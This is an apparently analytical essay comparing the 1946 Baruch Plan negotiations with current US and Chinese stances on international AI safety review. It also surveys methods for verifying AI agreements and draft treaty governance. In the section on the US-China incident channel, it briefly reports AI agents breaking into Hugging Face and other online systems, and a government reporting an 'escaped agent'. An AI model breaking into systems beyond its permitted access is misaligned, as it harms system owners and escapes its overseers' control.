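Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces Baruch's speech to the Commission on 14 June. He listed five offences, including having a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants, and obstructing its work. He named no specific penalties, though Zaidi and Dafoe count atomic attack among the possible ones. He insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", because a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months, leaving little time for debate.

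The United States would have lost its veto over atomic violations too. This was a small sacrifice in 1946, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council agreed.

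The order of the steps protected the United States better than a veto would have. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over its know-how only once an "adequate system" of control was working. Baruch didn't say who would decide whether the system was adequate. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn a good deal about Soviet resources, give up little, and then abandon the process.

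### The Soviet counter-proposal and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the Baruch Plan's order. Countries would first agree not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and destroy their stocks within three months. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. Zaidi and Dafoe count the three months from the treaty's entry into force, while the cable *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* counts them from signature. Countries would also have six months to pass laws against violations, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

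| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | They stay in national hands, but may not make weapons |
| Mining and refining | The Authority | Largely private industry, under the Authority's supervision | National hands |
| Punishment | No detailed scheme | Penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto | National laws, and Security Council action subject to the veto |
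| American bombs | Production stops at a later stage, on a date left open | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |

Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment entirely to national governments. He told a committee in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself. Gromyko also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

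The Americans would not disarm first, and the two sides made little progress. Gromyko stopped taking part in the Commission's debates on 17 December, saying he needed more time to study the proposals. He spoke again at the closing session, as Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reported.

The Commission approved the main points of the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, according to an Eisenhower Library chronology posted by the human rights group ICAAD. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) places it in the Commission. The ten votes and two abstentions match the Commission's twelve members. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council but not in the Commission. The Council received the Commission's report and in March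 1947 asked for another. By mid-1947, even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

### Why the plan failed

Historians have blamed the Baruch Plan's failure on American insincerity, Soviet refusal of inspection, the order of the plan's steps, and Joseph Stalin's determination to have a bomb. The documents give some support to each explanation.

The evidence for insincerity is strongest for the months after Baruch took over. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no deal to one with more concessions, and they expected that without a deal the United States would stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades.

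The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants seem to have believed in international control, and Truman was at least interested. Even an offer that is expected to be refused can be awkward to withdraw. If Stalin had accepted the Baruch Plan as it stood, instead of refusing it, Truman would probably have found it hard to back out in public.

Gromyko's dismissal of inspection supports the second explanation, as does Stalin's dislike of foreign missions on Soviet soil. Soviet leaders also had reason to worry about how Americans would use what inspectors found. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would also serve as a list of targets, and American generals such as Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities if Moscow did not accept the Baruch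 Plan.

The Soviet position on inspection softened late in 1946, according to cables from Stalin's files that Holloway describes. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose any form of verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested proposing permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. Such bodies would probably have been subject to a Soviet veto. The change came shortly after Skobel'tsyn's warning about appearances, so it may have been mainly for show. Still, the cables make it hard to argue that Moscow rejected even the word "inspection" throughout.

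Wallace made the best contemporary argument about the order of the steps in a July 1946 letter to Truman. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range aircraft and bases around much of the world. Baruch was asking Moscow to show both cards at the start, after which Washington would decide whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* complained that the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the process.

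Gromyko's order would have shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before it could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building one. American planners saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, which Western forces were too weak to stop. Even two sincere governments would have struggled with this, because whichever moved first would have been exposed until the other followed. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would almost certainly have looked to Moscow like a mortal threat.

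The remaining explanation is that Stalin would have built a bomb on any terms. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Holloway finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but cautions that this doesn't mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counter-proposal helped them do that.

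Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Gromyko was a loyal diplomat recalling events decades old, though he had been present. His account supports the charge that the Americans were insincere almost as well as it supports the claim that Stalin would never have agreed. If Gromyko was right, Stalin refused partly because of his view of the Americans, and nobody can know how he would have responded to an offer he believed.

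Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. This seems right, though the evidence about Stalin matters most, because his programme was under way before the Americans had a plan, so doubts about their sincerity can't explain why he started it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking in Washington would have saved the talks. They think success would have required a very different situation, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the two countries. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to intrusive inspections in 1987, when they were close to equal militarily.

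### What a monopolist was willing to offer

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons when it officially proposed an authority that could have punished it without its consent. The proposal disproves the strongest version of the claim that dominant powers always exempt themselves. Looking back in 1972, the House Foreign Affairs Committee called the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control in *The Baruch Plan*.

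However, the United States gave up little by making the offer. It kept building bombs during the talks, and under Baruch's terms it would have kept them until the final stages. A better test of its willingness would have come when the controls were working and the Authority asked for the bombs, but the process never got that far.

Officials also expected the monopoly to end, but they disagreed about how soon. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They favoured international inspection and the sharing of scientific information. Groves usually said twenty years, and he wanted either an enforceable ban or continued American supremacy. Truman believed Groves. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

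This split fits Ikenberry's theory that a leader accepts limits when it expects its advantage to fade. It also shows that the decision can depend heavily on who estimates how long the advantage will last. Groves controlled access to the secret information, so few people could challenge him. He withheld it even from the military. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. A government deciding whether to accept AI review would have a similar problem if it had to rely on its leading developers to tell it how far ahead they were.

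Nobody knows whether the United States would have ratified a treaty, because the talks never produced one for the Senate to vote on. Baruch had made his offer "subject of course to our constitutional processes", which meant that the Senate would have to consent. Public opinion was not encouraging. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, even though 90 percent expected other countries to learn to build one anyway. In a poll the next month, 67 percent wanted countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 percent favoured control through the Security Council, which could have enforced such an agreement.

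AI safety review would require less of the leader than the Baruch Plan in one respect, because the plan's Atomic Development Authority was to own and operate nuclear plants, whereas a reviewer would leave models with their developers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that one group of AI researchers has explicitly revived the Acheson-Lilienthal approach of international ownership, though researchers more often treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. AI is harder to monitor than uranium, and no AI disaster has yet shocked governments as Hiroshima did.

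Perhaps the most important difference from AI is ownership. The American government had paid for the bombs and controlled the plants that made them, so Truman could offer them to an international body without asking a company's permission. Even so, Baruch changed the plan partly to protect private business in mining and refining. A president who made the same offer for AI would be offering models that belong to private companies.

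## How the United States and China have answered proposals for AI oversight

The United States, which proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, now rejects international control of AI in any form. China, which trails the United States in AI, says it wants the United Nations to govern the technology. Neither government has accepted an obligation to let outsiders test its companies' models or to act on the results.

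### The American position since 2023

The United States used to be more receptive to proposals for AI oversight. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but it left each country to write its own policies and accepted that these might differ.

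A smaller group at Bletchley went further and backed government testing of new models before release. The United States and several leading developers joined this group, but China did not. The arrangement was voluntary, and national governments would run the tests.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security, so refusing to sign doesn't always mean opposing safety work. The statement created no duties, and the United States lost only goodwill by rejecting it.

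In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He repeated the point at a summit in India in February 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's closing declaration, which was voluntary and very general.

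That same month in New York, the UN General Assembly approved the forty members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. This vote is more revealing than the refusal in Paris because the panel can only give advice, so the American objection went beyond binding rules.

Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days after the launch of the Call for control of frontier AI. France had convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Kratsios told the members that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported. ("Superintelligence", or SI,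 is the Trump administration's preferred name for all AI.)

He objected to who would be in charge, not to testing as such. He said the American people's representatives would regulate for Americans, and other countries should do the same for their own people. He listed the government's work with frontier developers on "testing and evaluation of new model capabilities" among its achievements, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

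This argument from sovereignty is weaker than it sounds, because the American people's representatives would have to approve a review treaty before it could bind American companies. The argument does count against an agency that could later expand its own powers without Congress's approval, but a treaty could rule this out.

Trump had given the General Assembly a different reason the day before. He said that "whoever wins SI" would win overall and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". He promised not to stifle the technology's growth. An argument about winning a race leaves more room for a deal than one about sovereignty, because in principle it becomes much weaker if the rival has to slow down too.

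Trump spoke in similar terms at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he told the other leaders, adding that "we won't allow that to happen" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He may have meant only that the United States would stay out of such regulation, or that it would try to stop other countries from creating it. In the same speech he said that AI had "some bad elements" that governments had to manage very carefully.

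### What China says it supports

In October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, China put forward its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI and called for a system of testing based on levels of risk. On paper, this is close to what the Call asked for three years later.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. The Chinese government said it would help countries cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries' access to AI, and coordinate rules and standards. These aims did not include inspecting models. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). An organisation that offers poorer countries technology and training can win China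 their support without inspecting Chinese laboratories.

Chinese diplomats kept to this line in September 2026. At the Security Council meeting, China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Five days later, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China's new AI dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be "the main channel" and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN, which probably neither overstates nor understates its position.

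Review within the UN would also suit China. If a review agency depended on the Security Council for enforcement, China could veto action against its own companies, as the Soviet Union could have done under its 1946 proposals. If the agency answered to the General Assembly, where each country has one vote, China could draw on the support it has spent years building among developing countries. A review "within the UN" could therefore be strong or one that China could block, and Chinese officials have not specified which they want.

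China didn't sign the Call, even though an international institution was one of the Call's demands. The most likely reason is that mandatory testing and independent evaluation would apply to Chinese developers too. Beijing may also have disliked joining a text that European leaders had drafted outside UN procedures. It often complains about exclusive groups. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November, the foreign ministry objected to closed "small circles", according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). Unlike the Call, which was open to China, that declaration was aimed at competition with it.

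China does not offer foreign inspectors access to models, weights or training records in any of these statements. It might still accept inspectors under some terms, since it has accepted international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has a voluntary safeguards agreement for some civilian nuclear facilities. Neither agreement covers its nuclear weapons programme.

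China has binding domestic review. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion. The process focuses on political and other forbidden content rather than the dangers in the Call. Chinese developers are therefore used to asking for government permission, though from their own government.

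### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments were negotiating directly while their diplomats disagreed in New York. They had held one earlier round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024 under President Joe Biden. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

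The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the talks left out American controls on chip exports, the AI policy that hurts China most. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, so the officials who negotiate tariffs are also responsible for AI talks.

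When Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up the channel and hold regular talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Guo still called it AI two days later.

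Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had defined which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the details were still missing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than an agreement to establish one.

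VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports experts' views on what a working channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that the channel could be triggered when an AI agent breaks into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two countries to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

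Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system that required its major companies to report serious incidents. This could be the most important part, because a voluntary arrangement with Beijing would work only if Washington legally required its developers to report. But the channel would depend on each government reporting its own failures. A government that reports an escaped agent also reveals to its rival what its agents can do, so it has a reason not to report the most alarming incidents.

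Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to discussing safety review with the other. Exchanging methods would involve far less than testing each other's models, though shared methods would make it easier to agree on what counts as a failure. In an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argued that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

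The two governments planned a second round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead.

### Humans in military decisions

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called the agreement a major achievement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China was less specific in its summary of the meeting. It called for more coordination on AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times.

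The agreement has a precedent in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers much more, but its limits are vague. In the same interview he spoke of "any military decisions", "major military actions" and launching a "major military operation". Under the narrowest wording, a general could approve an offensive and leave AI to choose every target in it.

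Bessent mentioned no text, inspections or penalties. Compliance would also be very hard for an outsider to check, because an organisation chart would show little difference between a human who approves an AI's recommendation within two seconds and one who studies it for an hour. Even so, this is the only restriction on their own use of AI that the two leaders reportedly discussed in Shenzhen, and it concerns their armed forces, which states usually protect most carefully from outside rules.

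The table sets the two countries' positions beside what each text or decision required of them.

| Date | Text or decision | United States | China | Duty on the two states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | None |
| November 2023 | Government testing of new models | Joined | Did not join | None, voluntary |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Signed | None |
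| February 2026 | Members of the UN scientific panel | Voted against | Voted for | None, the panel only advises |
| September 2026 | Call for control of frontier AI | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |
| September 2026 | Incident channel and dialogue | Agreed | Agreed | To set up a channel and talk, with no agreed triggers |
| November 2026 | Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed, according to Bessent | Unclear, with no known means of checking |

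Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their tariff truce, which runs until 10 January, and a set of tariff cuts seem to depend on that meeting, and any AI item would have to compete with them for time. The United States is the host and has made "limiting regulatory burdens" one of its themes for the year, so a proposal for binding review is very unlikely to reach the leaders. According to a White House fact sheet from May, the two countries promised to support each other as hosts of APEC and the G20, which gives Beijing another reason not to press the subject in Miami. The most they could realistically agree on seems to be a definition of the incidents that each side must report.

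### Why Washington refuses

The evidence suggests that the Trump administration refuses binding constraint by outsiders but will accept voluntary arrangements that it finds useful, more than it suggests that the administration refuses any constraint at all. The strongest evidence for the broader refusal is what Trump and Kratsios have said and the vote against the scientific panel. The agreements with China do little to contradict it, because none of them obliges the United States to hold back a model or admit an inspector. But a government that wanted no limits of any kind would be unlikely to propose an alert system to its main rival or praise a rule about its own armed forces.

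The US administration may object only to constraint by weaker states. It denounces global governance at the UN, where small countries can outvote it, but holds talks with China, the one country close enough in AI to do it serious harm. It also signs agreements with weaker states when those agreements restrict a rival. The November supply-chain declaration protects technology that would give "hostile actors" a military advantage. Singapore signed both that declaration and the Call, so a country can help Washington guard its lead and still want outside checks on American models.

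The United States is also willing to review other countries' models. In September 2025 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and criticised their security. The theory of defensive dominance would predict this pattern, in which the leader examines others and exempts itself.

China hasn't obtained binding terms either, which counts against this reading. If Washington accepted constraint from an equal, the bilateral talks would probably show some sign of it, such as reciprocal visits by evaluators. Instead the administration tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent said afterwards that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China may not be an equal yet. Chris McGuire of the Council on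 Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. He thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship could support.

A more hopeful possibility is that the refusal is a bargaining position, which an accident or a new government could change. In the fifteen months between the Bletchley and Paris summits, the United States went from signing a warning about catastrophic harm to refusing a milder text. The difference was a new president. The country was the leading AI power throughout, so dominance alone can't explain the reversal.

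The Biden administration never offered binding multilateral review either. It backed declarations, voluntary testing and cooperation between national institutes. A future president who returned to that policy would bring the United States back into international talks, but binding review, the hardest part of the problem, would be no closer than it was in 2023. The Republican losses in the November 2026 midterm elections may change what Congress demands of AI companies, but Congress can't make a president negotiate a treaty.

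So far, accidents seem to have made Washington more willing to exchange warnings, but not to submit to review. The two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue in May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in did not start the talks. It may well have shaped them, since Bessent's September proposal was about incidents and would cover cases like it. That same week, Trump and Kratsios restated their opposition to global governance more sharply than before. A disaster with many deaths might have a different effect, but the record gives no basis for estimating how large it would have to be.

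A government that is bargaining usually says what it wants in return. Baruch said what the United States wanted before it would give up its bombs. Neither Trump nor Kratsios has said that the United States would accept review if, for example, China accepted it first or the agency had no power over military models. Until one of them does, calling the US stance a bargaining position is a guess about their intentions. Judging by Trump's argument about the race, the condition might be proof that China is slowing down as well.

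Trump and Xi have accepted almost the same obligations on AI oversight. Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi, which is a fair description only of their speeches.

### Whether China's support costs it anything

American opposition lets China support oversight at little risk. China gets credit with other countries now, and would have to undergo review only if an agreement came into force. Suppose the credit is worth 1 to China and undergoing review would be a loss of 10. If American opposition reduces the chance of an agreement to 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.2, well below the value of the credit. The expected loss equals the credit at a 10 percent chance. Above that, a China that cared only about these two things would do better to find objections, so its earlier speeches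 would not have shown what it would do.

Binding review might benefit China rather than burden it. China trails the United States, so a review that delayed the most capable models would delay American ones first and give Chinese developers time to catch up. China could then sincerely support binding review for reasons that have little to do with safety, and stop supporting it once its own models led. A rule that applied only above a high capability threshold would suit China especially well.

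China's behaviour on military AI gives some reason for doubt. In September 2024 about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul. China attended but did not endorse it. This is one of the few cases in which China could not rely on the United States to block a proposal, but it is only one case, and it concerned weapons rather than commercial models.

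China's support for the UN may constrain it slightly later. If a future American president agreed to negotiate, China would be embarrassed to reject the institution it had been recommending since 2023. But embarrassment does little to constrain a great power, and China could always dispute the details.

China could show that it is serious about oversight without waiting for the United States by inviting foreign evaluators to test one of its leading models before release and promising to act on their findings. Several of the best Chinese models have published weights, which anyone can download and test, so evaluators would see little that the developer wasn't about to make public. Promising to act on the findings would be harder. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw it after a bad finding, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.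 A developer that publishes its weights would therefore have to wait for the reviewers before every release, while its American competitors would not.

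## Whether inspection and exit terms could make review acceptable

A government that rejects one treaty may accept another on the same subject with better terms. Washington could be refusing binding AI review because of the terms it expects, such as Chinese inspectors in American laboratories and votes for countries without leading models. A dominant developer or state would probably care most about what inspectors see, who acts on their findings, and how a party can leave.

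Nobody has offered the United States good terms for a safety review, so we don't know whether it would accept them. The closest evidence comes from researchers' draft agreements and their methods for checking compliance. Most of these proposals limit how powerful a model anyone may train, which is a bigger concession for a leading developer or state than a safety review. Reviewers would still need many of the same checks, because a developer could otherwise submit a safe model for testing and use a different one.

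### Why checking conflicts with secrecy

A treaty on a secret technology needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but that inspection can expose what each side most wants to hide. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off helps explain why arms control is so rare. If catching cheating takes more inspection than the inspected side can safely allow, the governments can't reach a deal even if both want one.

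American and Soviet inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build them. An AI inspector often needs to examine the secret itself. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and an inspector could remember a training method without copying anything.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to reduce this trade-off. The study is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and had not been formally peer reviewed. They divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer has truthfully described its use of AI chips, including which model it trained and how that model performed in tests. They must also confirm that the developer is not using undeclared chips for something else. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

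One of their examples is close to a safety review. A rule might forbid the wide release of a model until tests showed that it would not make weapons of mass destruction much easier to get. To enforce it, inspectors would need the test result and proof that the company had released the model that was tested, but they would not need to take away a copy of the model.

### What each check would reveal

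The simplest check is to count chips. Leading models need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. A verifier could also estimate each chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers in known places.

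Counting chips shows how much computing power a country has, but not what the country uses it for. Inspectors can learn more by monitoring the data centre. With existing methods, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one. Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips could therefore prevent a large training run while still letting a company serve its customers. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. Power meters and devices that intercept traffic between chips could provide more evidence, though power readings alone are probably too crude to catch a state determined to cheat.

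A more thorough method is to audit the developer's own records. The developer logs what its chips have done, and verifiers rerun a sample of the work to see whether they get the same results. They then check whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden project.

The answer depends on how strict the rule is. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verifiers can account for 95 percent of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for. A training run at the limit in one draft agreement, described below, would take about 280,000. Verifiers would need to explain nearly everything the chips did to rule out a violation.

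People who work on AI are another source of evidence. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) roughly estimates that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. Interviews need no new technology, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to talk or lies unconvincingly.

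| Check | What a rival could learn | Readiness, according to the reports of 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips | The number, type and location of the chips | Could start at once, given physical access |
| Chips report their location | Perhaps only a rough location | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Data-centre monitoring | How busy the chips are, and perhaps whether they are training a model | Connection limits are close, but other devices need development |
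| Repeating reported work | Code, data and training methods, unless the computer that repeats the work keeps them sealed | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Sealed tests of a model | Test results, in principle without the weights | Simple versions are close, but may not withstand attacks by states |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever staff know and are willing to say | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

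The checks that are ready now rely mostly on site inspections and interviews, while those that would best protect secrets need years of work. Scher and Thiergart find it somewhat reassuring that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A leading developer or state would be less reassured, because it would have to reveal more until the technology is ready.

Waiting for better technology also makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could do the same work after three years with about 4 percent of the computing power. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller sites, which are harder to find than the largest data centres, which stand out by their size and power use.

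A safety review could begin with only some of the full set of checks. Sealed tests of submitted models and a count of chips would reveal fairly little about the leader's methods, but they would give much weaker assurance about models that the developer kept secret. Even if the sealing were perfect, the results would depend on the quality of the tests, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluating models is still immature.

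### Who would decide

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform. Some models had already used more. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility.

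An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the inspections. The council could add members or invite other countries to its discussions, but it would not have to give them a vote.

Other proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like it, and Guterres welcomed the idea of a similar agency for AI. Scher and colleagues say their council imitates the IAEA's board, but the resemblance is weak.

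| Decision | Draft agreement | International Atomic Energy Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | The United States and China at first | A board of 35 states |
| Voting | Consensus | Usually a majority, with no veto |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Both council members must agree | The agency can request it, and the board can demand it |
| Finding a violation | Both council members must agree | The board decides |
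| Enforcement | Sanctions, with sabotage or military force by individual states as a last resort | The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council |

The draft would win the two leading powers' consent by giving them the decisive say. If China suspected a secret American data centre, for example, a surprise inspection would need American approval. The draft does not require a council member under suspicion to abstain, so the United States could apparently block the inspection and any finding that followed, while a smaller country under suspicion would have no vote.

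However, the draft contains a much stronger constraint on the leaders. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American company's training run on American soil, and an American inspector could do the same to a Chinese company in China.

The effect of a shared veto depends on what happens when the parties disagree. If inspections need consent, disagreement protects the suspected party from inspection, so a leader that wanted to look cooperative could accept that veto while giving up little. A shared veto over its own training runs would be a real concession, because disagreement would stop them.

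The leader's power to block inspections might also protect it less than it appears to. The draft lets a party with credible evidence of a serious violation act alone, first through measures such as sanctions and, if those fail, through cyberattacks or strikes on AI hardware. A rival could treat a blocked inspection as part of that evidence. The council could later review the action, but the country that took it could apparently block a finding against itself too.

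No member of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board can veto its findings, even serious ones. In September 2005 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. But nobody has tested this procedure on the nuclear powers, which are exempt from compulsory inspections and can veto enforcement in the Security Council. An AI agency with the same voting rules could overrule a leading developer or state only if its founders left out the exemptions that made the atomic agency acceptable to the nuclear powers.

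*Part III* of a series on controlling AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to make rules binding without a court or a council vote. A small, tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip would enforce them, for example by refusing to train a large model that had not passed certain safety checks. New rules would need digital signatures from every member of a group of major states, so each could veto a change but none could cancel an existing rule alone.

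In one version, the rules would expire after about three months unless a majority of those states extended them. This would stop a single country from paralysing the system by refusing to sign. A majority could also outvote a leader on whether to keep an existing rule, which is more than the draft agreement allows. The system would first need working technology, and a chip may have no way to detect many harms because they depend on what people do with a model's output.

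### Leaving, and lifting the limits

Exit terms pull in opposite directions. A leader is more likely to join a treaty it can leave easily, but the other members get less from its promise. Finke, whose treaty would cap the computing power used in training, judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: whether the condition shows that the danger has really fallen.
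- *Preservation of sovereignty*: how far states keep control over their own decisions, including the decision to leave.
- *Verifiability*: whether everyone can tell when the condition has been met.
- *Precedent*: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

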